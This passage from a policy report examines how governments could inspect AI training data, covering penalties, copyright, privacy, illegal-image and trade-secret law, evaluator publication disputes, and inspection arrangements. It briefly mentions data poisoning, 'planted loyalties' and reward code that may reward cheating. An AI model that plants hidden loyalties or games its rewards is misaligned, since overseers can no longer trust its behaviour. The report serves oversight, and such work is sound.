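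Penalties matter because most of these checks have only a chance of catching a lie. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will cheat only if it is unlikely to get caught. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for an inaccurate answer, or €300 million if the turnover is €10 billion. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which might be less than the cost of retraining a model on clean data. CAISI and UK AISI would have to write their own penalties into their agreements, perhaps the loss of government contracts. The rules should also treat a prompt correction more leniently than a lie, or a company that discovers a missing file will have a reason to keep quiet.

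## Do copyright and privacy law stand in the way?

Neither copyright nor privacy law rules out government inspection of training data, but both limit how an evaluator can do it. A government runs little copyright risk if it searches a corpus on the developer's own computers, but more if it takes away a full copy. The developer faces a greater risk, because whatever the evaluator finds could become evidence in a lawsuit. European privacy regulators can already demand to see training data, but only to enforce privacy law. An auditor who copies child abuse images may be committing a crime.

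### May the state copy or search a corpus?

Almost every large corpus contains copyrighted text. Copyright restricts copying, not reading, so the legal risk depends on how much the evaluator copies. An evaluator who searches for virology protocols on the developer's computers makes brief copies in memory and perhaps keeps a few excerpts, while one who takes the whole corpus to a government laboratory reproduces millions of protected works.

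Copyright owners can sue the US government for infringement only by claiming money in the Court of Federal Claims within three years. They can't get an order to stop an inspection. This rule is in 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), which the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States* reprints, and it also covers contractors who act for the government with its authorisation or consent. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026) explains that a contractor sued in an ordinary federal court can have the case dismissed. This would protect a private laboratory that CAISI hired to search a corpus, but probably not the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, because they would work for the developer. The rule doesn't apply to claims that arise abroad, such as a claim over copying from a data centre in Ireland.

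A government that lost such a case would owe at least the minimum statutory damages, normally $750 for each work registered in time. For 482,000 books, about the number in the Anthropic settlement described below, that comes to $361.5 million.

The government would probably not have to pay this bill, because of the fair use doctrine. Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending on the purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The US Department of Justice advised in *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials is a Noninfringing “Fair Use”* (1999) that government copying is often fair use but never automatically so. It wrote the opinion for the Department of Commerce, which now houses CAISI.

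Most of the considerations in that opinion favour an evaluator. The government wouldn't profit from the copies, would show them to only a few officials, and would be protecting the public. It would also be looking for facts, such as whether the corpus contains a protocol, and copyright doesn't protect facts. The opinion cites cases in which courts let companies copy whole computer programs to study the unprotected ideas inside them.

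The amount of copying is the main difficulty. The US Department of Justice distinguished copying for an immediate purpose from systematically building an archive for possible future use, which is harder to defend. The leading case on government photocopying concerned the National Institutes of Health library, which copied about 930,000 pages of journal articles for its researchers in 1970. The government won, but only after the Supreme Court split evenly. The library also generally limited researchers to one copy of an article and one article from an issue, while a full copy of a training corpus would have no such limits.

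A 2026 appeal court decision gives evaluators another reason not to copy the training corpus. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on summaries written by its competitor Thomson Reuters, although it could have used the court opinions themselves. The court rejected its fair use defence, remarking that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", according to The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training Rejects Non-Generative AI’s*. An evaluator that could have searched the corpus on the developer's computers would have trouble explaining why it needed its own copy.

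In the EU, *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) lets member states allow copyright exceptions for public security and for the proper performance of administrative proceedings. Searching training data for virology protocols arguably serves public security, and a formal evaluation by the AI Office looks like an administrative proceeding. But the exceptions are optional, so an evaluator has to check the law of the country where the copying happens. The use must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. A temporary index used only for searching should pass that test, but a permanent government library of pirated novels might not.

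UK law excuses any copying that an Act of Parliament specifically authorises. No Act authorises UK AISI to inspect a corpus, so it can't use this exception, but a short clause in a future AI law would change that. Another exception permits computer analysis for non-commercial research by someone who has lawful access to the work. It might cover UK AISI, but it is unclear whether an evaluator has lawful access to a book that the developer downloaded illegally, and pirated books are among the more likely things for an evaluator to find.

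### What a finding could cost the developer

Inspection doesn't make lawful training unlawful, but it can reveal infringement that nobody outside the company knew about, and infringement claims can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in 2024. It is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing separately.

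Suppose a safety evaluator notices that a developer took another 100,000 books from pirate sites. If the authors found out and settled at the same price, the developer would pay them $300 million. A developer might rather pay the Commission's fine for an inaccurate answer than risk that. For the company with €10 billion in turnover in the earlier example, the fine would be far less than Anthropic paid in its settlement with authors.

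A developer's legal risk depends mostly on how it got the books. In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz* ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a "central library". Under that ruling, a developer that bought its books would have little to fear from an evaluator who found them in the corpus. The source log could do the most damage because it shows where the books came from.

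Other American courts may take a different view. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) summarises the position in early November 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a second judge also found fair use, but warned that authors might win a later case by showing that AI-written text was flooding their market. In the ROSS case, the appeal court counted harm to the potential market for licensing text as training data, and other copyright owners will certainly cite that reasoning. But the court expressly distinguished generative AI, because ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages. No appeal court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use, and the large group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft is still pending.

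The US government has taken the developers' side in those cases. The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* reports that the government filed a brief on 1 September 2026 arguing that training on copyrighted text is generally fair use. The brief doesn't bind the court. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants judges to treat internal copying separately from what a model shows the public. The same argument would help CAISI defend its own copying, which would also be internal. The US Copyright Office was more cautious in a 2025 report, which said that whether training is fair use depends on the facts of each case, including where the developer got its material.

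On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion on the court's first generative AI case. The Hungarian publisher Like Company claimed that Google had used its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) quotes Szpunar as writing that an exception for text and data mining "freely" permits training.

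The exception applies only if the developer had lawful access to the work and the owner had not opted out, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026). Whether a developer met those conditions for a given website depends on when it crawled the site and what the site's terms were that day, both of which a good source log would show. Szpunar also advised the court not to rule on training in this case, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. His opinion isn't binding, and the court has yet to rule. A Munich court had already taken a harder line in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models infringed copyright by memorising German song lyrics.

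The UK still has no ruling on whether training infringes copyright. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped that part of its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Training logs that recorded the location of each run would have been relevant to that claim. The High Court rejected Getty's second claim, that supplying the finished model in the UK infringed its copyright because making the model there would have been illegal (Adde, 2026). In December 2025 a judge gave Getty permission to appeal on what counts as an "infringing copy".

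### How findings could reach copyright owners

A copyright owner who is already suing a developer in the US can demand the training data directly from the developer, and lawyers in several cases have searched it in secure inspection rooms. Subpoenaing the government is therefore most useful when the evaluator has produced something new, such as a list of suspicious sources or notes of an interview with an engineer. Federal agencies often resist subpoenas in private lawsuits, but a court can order them to comply.

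People can file freedom-of-information requests without a lawsuit. In old guidance, the US Department of Justice pointed out that copyright law regulates the copying and distribution of documents but not access to them, so it can conflict with freedom-of-information law. An agency would be more likely to refuse a request by citing trade secrets or confidential commercial information than by citing copyright. A judge might accept that argument for a developer's filter code but still order the release of a memo about pirated books. An evaluator who never took a copy of the corpus would have less to hand over.

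An evaluator could also refer a finding to whoever enforces copyright. In the US, private owners do most of the enforcement, and CAISI has no copyright role. In the EU, the AI Office checks both whether developers meet their safety duties and whether they have a policy for complying with copyright law, and it has already asked companies about these policies. The AI Act's preamble says the Office should not check training data for infringement work by work, but nothing obvious would stop officials from acting on something they saw during a safety evaluation.

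Copyright claims can also lead to the destruction of evidence that a safety evaluator needs. The *Bartz* settlement obliges Anthropic to destroy the pirated files remaining in its systems, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. Authors can reasonably ask for this, but if another developer had trained on such files and then destroyed them, nobody could later check the complete corpus for hazardous material. A court could avoid this by letting a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy for safety purposes only.

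### Should the law keep findings out of lawsuits?

A developer will share more if it knows the evaluator's findings can't be used against it in a copyright case. The simplest protection is to limit how the findings can be used, as the US does with air-crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of a crash, but people who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence. They can still prove the same facts in other ways. An AI law could likewise stop a publisher from using an evaluator's report in court, while letting the publisher demand the source log from the developer.

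A legal privilege would go further by also keeping the evaluator's records secret. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, already has one. Courts can't order it to hand over inspection records in a civil lawsuit, and the public can't get them through freedom-of-information requests. A similar privilege for AI evaluators would cover their search results and interview notes.

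The third remedy is to separate safety evaluators from copyright enforcers by forbidding the evaluators to pass on what they find. This would matter most in the EU, where the AI Office would have to divide its own staff. It wouldn't protect against subpoenas, so a developer would probably want one of the other protections as well.

Copyright owners have good reason to object that all this would shield infringement. Szpunar remarked that there was no evidence that Google had trained on the Hungarian articles. In a statement published as GreatReporter's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council answered that an absence of evidence doesn't show that no use occurred, and asked how publishers can enforce their rights when they can't find out whether a company used their work. If an official had searched Google's corpus and found the articles,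 a strict secrecy rule would have left Like Company to argue its case without information the government already had.

How much a shield would hurt copyright owners depends on what other evidence they can get. American courts give both sides broad rights to each other's documents, so an author who has already sued would lose little, but one who doesn't yet know that a developer used her book would lose more, because she might never sue. European courts usually order a company to produce evidence only after the claimant has presented the evidence it can reasonably get, so European publishers would depend more on an evaluator's findings.

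A limit on using the evaluator's own findings seems defensible if the developer's original records stay open to the courts, since the copyright owner wouldn't have had those findings without the inspection. But the law would need to make clear that showing a source log to an evaluator doesn't shield it from the courts, and it should require the developer to preserve the log. A broad privilege over everything an evaluator has seen would be much harder to justify. None of these protections should cover serious crimes, such as knowingly keeping child abuse images.

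### Privacy regulators can already ask for the data

Training corpora contain personal data because the web does. Filters such as the one the Olmo team used on academic PDFs remove some of it, but no filter can reliably recognise every name, address or account of someone's illness. Several leading developers also train on consumers' chatbot conversations unless users opt out, and these conversations include things people would never post on a website.

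The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives national data protection authorities a clearer right to the data than the AI Act gives the AI Office. Under Article 58, an authority can access all the personal data and information it needs for its tasks, enter a company's premises and examine its equipment. A company that fails to give access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The UK's data protection regulator has similar powers.

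European data protection authorities can use their powers only to enforce data protection law. They could search a corpus for medical records or phone numbers, but could hardly justify searching it for virology protocols. For now, these authorities have the strongest right of any European body to see training data, but no mandate to look for most of the hazards that concern a safety evaluator.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models at the request of Ireland's authority. The board concluded that trained models are not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to them, although developers sometimes argue otherwise. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their personal data by querying it. Authorities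 have to judge this case by case. They should look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, and how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and extraction.

The tests on books showed that a failed extraction proves little, so an authority has good reason to check the filters and the data too before accepting that a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, a developer whose documents don't support its claim of anonymity may have broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. An authority can also order a developer to delete unlawfully used data and, in some cases, the model itself.

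Privacy authorities have investigated AI training mostly to decide whether companies were entitled to use personal data. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court over its use of European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August that year. The commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. South Korea's privacy regulator looked more closely at what the data contained. After examining six AI services, it recommended in March 2024 that developers do more to remove identity numbers and other sensitive details from text taken from the web. Regulators can settle questions like X's right to use the posts largely from documents, so these cases are only a limited precedent for an evaluator who wants to search a whole corpus.

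Privacy law also affects how a developer can share data with safety evaluators. A company that must obey a legal demand can rely on that duty to justify disclosing personal data. UK AISI can only ask for data, so the company would need another legal justification and would have to share no more than the evaluation requires. A US government demand for data held in Europe would be even harder to meet. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order isn't enough to justify handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it, although the company may find other legal grounds for the transfer.

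### When an evaluator could also be a spy

A security agency that held a searchable training corpus could use it to look up people as well as protocols. An official could search for a journalist's name and find old forum posts, leaked documents and pages the journalist had since deleted. Access to chatbot conversations would add more to the agency's power than access to public web pages, which governments can already find through search engines or download from Common Crawl. Nobody outside the company can otherwise search the conversations, and they may reveal a person's health, politics or legal troubles.

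The European Commission can make a developer switch off logging, but this also removes a record that could show an official searching for a person's name. The evaluators should therefore keep their own log, and someone outside their organisation should check it.

In the US, the Fourth Amendment often requires the government to get a warrant before searching something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. A public web page gets little protection. Conversations with a chatbot might get more, but courts have traditionally held that people give up some privacy when they hand information to a company. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for mobile phone location records, but it is unsettled how far its reasoning extends to chatbots. The Stored Communications Act also bars some communication services from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers'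 messages, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot is such a service.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies handle records about citizens and permanent residents, but mainly when an agency retrieves the records by name or another personal identifier. If CAISI searched a corpus only for laboratory terms, much of the Act might not apply. It would be more likely to apply if staff began looking people up. The Act also limits the collection of records about how people exercise their freedom of speech. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies have exemptions from parts of the Act, which matters if CAISI shares a corpus with them.

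The European Commission has to follow its own version of the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees its compliance. It may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, with narrow exceptions, and must collect no more than it needs. National security is largely outside EU law, but the Court of Justice has set some limits. In 2020 it ruled that governments can't require telecoms companies to indiscriminately hand over their customers' traffic and location data to security agencies.

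British intelligence agencies need a warrant to keep and examine large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. Since 2024, lighter rules have applied to datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which might include a crawl of the public web. The warrant rules would apply to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, if it obtained such a corpus, but they don't apply to UK AISI because it belongs to the science department.

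The most useful protection would probably be a ban on searching for named people and on passing the corpus to police or intelligence agencies. An evaluator looking for virology protocols rarely needs to identify anyone. But an evaluator checking for planted loyalties may have to search for the politician or company that a model seems to favour, so the ban would need a procedure for approving such searches and recording the reason. Users' conversations need stricter rules than web pages, and an evaluator should leave them out unless the question is about them.

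### Illegal images

Copyright owners and privacy regulators can choose not to act against a careful auditor, but criminal law on child abuse images often leaves no such discretion. Under UK law, downloading or copying one of these images counts as making it. Someone who needed to do so to prevent, detect or investigate a crime has a defence, but it is uncertain whether a general safety audit qualifies. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images. Its narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, so it wouldn't help an evaluator whose copy of an image corpus contained a thousand. There is no general exemption for researchers.

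Evaluators can check for child sexual abuse images without viewing or copying them by using hashes from authorised bodies, such as NCMEC in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. A program on the developer's computers compares each file's hash with the list and gives the evaluator only the matching file's number and source address. If someone needs to check a match, an authorised body does it. The developer reports the file and isolates it while police decide whether they need it. NCMEC could do little with a match that lacked a source address, as happened with Amazon's reports.

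This doesn't work for images that no one has catalogued. Someone has to look at whatever a classifier flags, and most government evaluators would have no more right to do that than Thiel's team had. They would need to involve the police or a body like the Internet Watch Foundation from the start.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a partial solution, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate abuse images. Without permission, a tester whose prompt succeeded would have created an illegal image. The proposal concerned model outputs, so it wouldn't by itself let an auditor copy or open suspicious files in a training dataset. Hash matching remains the safer way to check those files, even if the evaluator has permission to test the model.

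## How strong is the trade-secret objection?

Trade secrecy is a strong reason not to publish a developer's data mixture or reward code, but a weak reason to stop government evaluators from seeing them in confidence. American and European law already let regulators examine business secrets and forbid officials from leaking them. The objection is strongest when an evaluator wants to tell the public about a risk, because the evidence for the risk may also be the information a rival would most want.

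### The developers' case

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by Elon Musk's AI company, contains a detailed case for secrecy. xAI argues that AI models differ largely because developers train them on different data. Its example is legal text. Many developers might use the websites of American courts, but some might also use Justia, a legal website, or assemble lawyers' briefs that aren't public. A rival that learned about those sources would immediately try to get them too. xAI also claims as secrets the size of its datasets, its methods of cleaning them and its choice of mixture.

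*DoReMi*, a 2023 paper by Xie, Pham and colleagues at Google and Stanford University, measured how much a good data mixture can improve a model, which the filing doesn't do. The team used a model with 280 million parameters to find better proportions for the Pile, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the new mixture. The larger model matched one trained on the Pile's default proportions in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher on average. A saving on that scale would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $38 million. Commercial developers have presumably improved on the Pile's defaults already, so they would probably gain less by copying a competitor's mixture.

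A good data mixture takes many experiments to find but can be copied in a minute. The main weights in Olmo 3's mixture are six numbers, which an evaluator could memorise.

A court cannot undo the disclosure once a rival's engineers know the numbers, and the developer may be unable to prove that they used them. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly passed on. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI may have been wrong about OpenAI, but a developer whose secrets did leak through an evaluator would face the same burden.

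An evaluator could also leak secrets by accident. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of people, and someone who has spent a month reading reward code will take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Government computers are vulnerable too. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the email of the US Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

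These are serious concerns, but a rival can't simply reuse a stolen data mixture without the particular pool of data its developer tuned it to. The mixture also loses value as developers move on to new models.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group, also objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted work that it got from other people. That is a reasonable moral complaint, but it doesn't defeat the legal claim, because American courts have accepted that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

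### What the law protects

Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. xAI says its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open datasets only while they need them.

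Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general descriptions, which reveal less. For example, a developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule that makes its filter unusually good.

A company can share a trade secret without losing it, provided the recipient has to keep it confidential. Drug companies routinely give the US Food and Drug Administration details of their manufacturing methods, which remain trade secrets. Publishing a trade secret, however, permanently ends its secrecy.

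The US Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a pesticide. The agency could disclose some of the data and use them when it considered rivals' applications.

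The court looked at what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing them would be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew the EPA might disclose its data and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim over those data.

By this reasoning, a law that required developers to show officials their training code in confidence should survive a takings claim, at least for models trained after the law passed. If officials then broke that confidence by publishing the code, the government might have to compensate the developers.

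Developers could answer that selling software is ordinary business, not a special benefit from the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell produce as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon is arguably closer to the pesticides in *Monsanto* than to the produce in *Horne*.

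Developers have a better precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required cigarette makers to list each brand's added ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck the law down, although the judges in the majority did not all give the same reasons.

The lead opinion weighed three factors that courts use when a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it: the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Publication would have made it much easier for rivals to copy the recipes. The opinion held that a state that wants to destroy valuable secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

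A published data mixture would closely resemble one of those ingredient lists. *Reilly* is therefore a good argument against making developers publish exact mixtures, but not a good one against confidential inspection. Federal law already required cigarette makers to give the US health department a confidential list of ingredients, though without brand names.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022.

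xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company during the case. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was unconstitutionally vague.

xAI's boldest argument was that the law takes away the owner's right to exclude others, which is the essential feature of a trade secret, and so counts as a taking without any weighing of factors. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. xAI relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not make farms admit union organisers without paying. But the Court also said that the government can generally require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or licence. American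 developers don't need a licence to sell a model today, though S. 2938 would bring the law closer to requiring one by barring developers who refuse to cooperate from deploying their systems.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general rather than its own practices. The company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty.

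xAI came closer on free speech, where PPC Land reports that the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win. That was not enough for an injunction.

The company appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

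The result of xAI's lawsuit will have little bearing on confidential inspection. If xAI wins, it will probably be because AB 2013 makes developers disclose information to the public, including their rivals. xAI also complains that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential, but an inspection law could easily provide one. Hattingh also thinks that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need for the information.

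If xAI loses, the government still won't have established a right to see training data, because AB 2013 requires much less than that. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, defends the law partly on the ground that it doesn't require developers to hand over datasets or reveal source code.

xAI's filing also contains some unintended support for inspection. To show that training data are valuable secrets, it cites court orders that protect them in lawsuits against AI companies. Under such orders, the other side's lawyers can examine the data if they follow strict confidentiality rules. If a court can trust an opponent's lawyers on those terms, it is hard to argue that no government evaluator could be trusted too.

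### What binds the officials

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. A separate law on trade-secret theft applies to everyone and allows sentences of up to ten years. Neither law would compensate the developer or do much about an evaluator who joined a rival and made better decisions because of what they remembered. CAISI would also have to include confidentiality terms in its contractors' contracts, since the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers government employees.

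The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that an agency can withhold commercial information from freedom-of-information requests as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, without proof that releasing it would cause serious competitive harm. The court left open whether the government must also have promised confidentiality, so a developer should get that promise in writing. British freedom-of-information law has exemptions for trade secrets and for information that others provided in confidence.

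Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

Some trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops each country from requiring access to a foreign company's code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling the software there. A regulator can still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreement with the UK has a similar ban, with exceptions that include demands from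 courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators.

If Canada wanted to examine one OpenAI model, it could probably use the exception. It would have a weaker case if it required every American developer to deposit its training code before selling anything. Training data aren't source code, so trade clauses that protect source code don't obviously cover them. The United States also has no comprehensive free-trade agreement with the EU or the UK, so American developers can't rely on such a clause against either.

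### The fight over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals.

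Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information as standard practice. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

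Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Newer evaluators get less access and need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details about computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

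The most important point, made by one of Reuters' sources, is that a company's valuable secrets can also be the facts someone needs to judge a model's risk. METR encountered this problem in a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

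Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is partly about safety and may well be sincere, but it is also convenient for Anthropic and would justify hiding almost anything that makes a model better.

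METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A private evaluator may still hesitate to press a company it depends on for access. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, that its need for good working relationships had affected which redactions it challenged. A government evaluator with legal powers would have less reason to hold back, and it could give the full evidence to other officials even if the public saw only the conclusions.

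A developer can sometimes disclose a risk without revealing the trade secret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut one incident entirely from a risk report. A Claude model's review of the report included the criticism that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version, and the company called the review's criticisms fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the suggestion is sensible because the public can learn, for instance, that graders saw a model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes without learning what the tasks were.

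### Which secrets does an evaluator need?

Most of a typical source list is worth little to a rival, because every developer knows about sources like Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The valuable entries are unusual ones, such as a licensed archive or a contractor that writes excellent mathematics problems. Evaluators need the whole list to check whether a filter covered every source and whether outsiders could have poisoned any of them. The developer could show evaluators the full list on its own computers and let them publish only broad categories, perhaps with code names for the licensed sources.

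Developers may also want to hide the list of data sources because it could expose them to copyright claims. That isn't a good trade-secret argument, because a trade secret must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and competitors already know where to find the pirate libraries.

The case for hiding a safety filter's thresholds from an evaluator is much weaker. A threshold means nothing without its classifier, and a rival doesn't get a more capable model by learning how someone else removes virology protocols. But the evaluator can't judge the filter without the threshold, the code and samples of what the filter kept and removed. The developer has a good reason to keep these from the public, because an attacker could use them to write poisoned documents that pass the filter. Filters that select high-quality text are more valuable to a rival, and an evaluator investigating hazards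 could often do without their exact settings.

The developers' claim is strongest for the exact pretraining mixture, which is tiny, easy to copy and potentially worth millions of dollars. But an evaluator seldom needs all of it. An evaluator who wants to know how often the model trained on a virology protocol needs the repetition count for that document, not the weight of every topic. For many other questions, a range would be enough, such as "scientific papers made up 10–15% of the data".

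Post-training mixtures are different because an evaluator would need the real proportions to find some problems. For example, Anthropic traced a model's excessive refusals to an imbalance between safety datasets. An evaluator would also need the real proportions to re-run part of the training and check that the developer's records were true.

Reward code can take engineers months to build, and a rival could use it to learn how to teach a model difficult skills. But it is also the best evidence of whether a developer rewarded cheating or penalised candid reasoning.

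To answer a specific question, such as whether a model's reasoning affects its scores, the evaluator can write a test for the developer to run, and the developer doesn't have to reveal any of its tasks. But an evaluator who can only submit tests will find only the problems they thought to test for, so they also need to read some of the reward code, including parts the developer didn't choose.

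## How could inspection be arranged to limit leaks?

A government could inspect training data in a controlled room at the developer's offices, through staff who work inside the company, by sending searches for the developer to run, or on secure hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other. Evaluators in a controlled room or inside the company can follow up on what they find, but they could later leak what they remember. Remote searches and secure hardware expose less information, but evaluators also find less with them. A controlled room is probably the best choice for most inspections. Practical experience so far comes mostly from lawsuits and private evaluators, not government inspectors.

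Suppose a government has a list of 200 laboratory protocols for making pathogens more dangerous, and wants to find every document in a developer's corpus that contains one. The developer doesn't want anyone to copy its corpus, and the government wants to keep its list secret, because the list would help a terrorist and because a developer that had seen it could delete those 200 protocols and leave similar ones in place. The search itself would be easy, since a program that reads one gigabyte a second would get through Olmo 3's 36.5 terabytes of deduplicated web text in about ten hours. The difficulty is deciding whose computer runs the program and who sees the results.

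*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes "capability reconstruction", a kind of leak that matters especially for data and code. Someone learns enough about a developer's training methods and data pipelines to build a similar model without stealing the original. The paper also lists accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. The project, which Google supported, covered only private evaluators. However, the security principles it draws on, that each person should see only what the task requires and only for a limited time, suit governments too.

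### Controlled rooms

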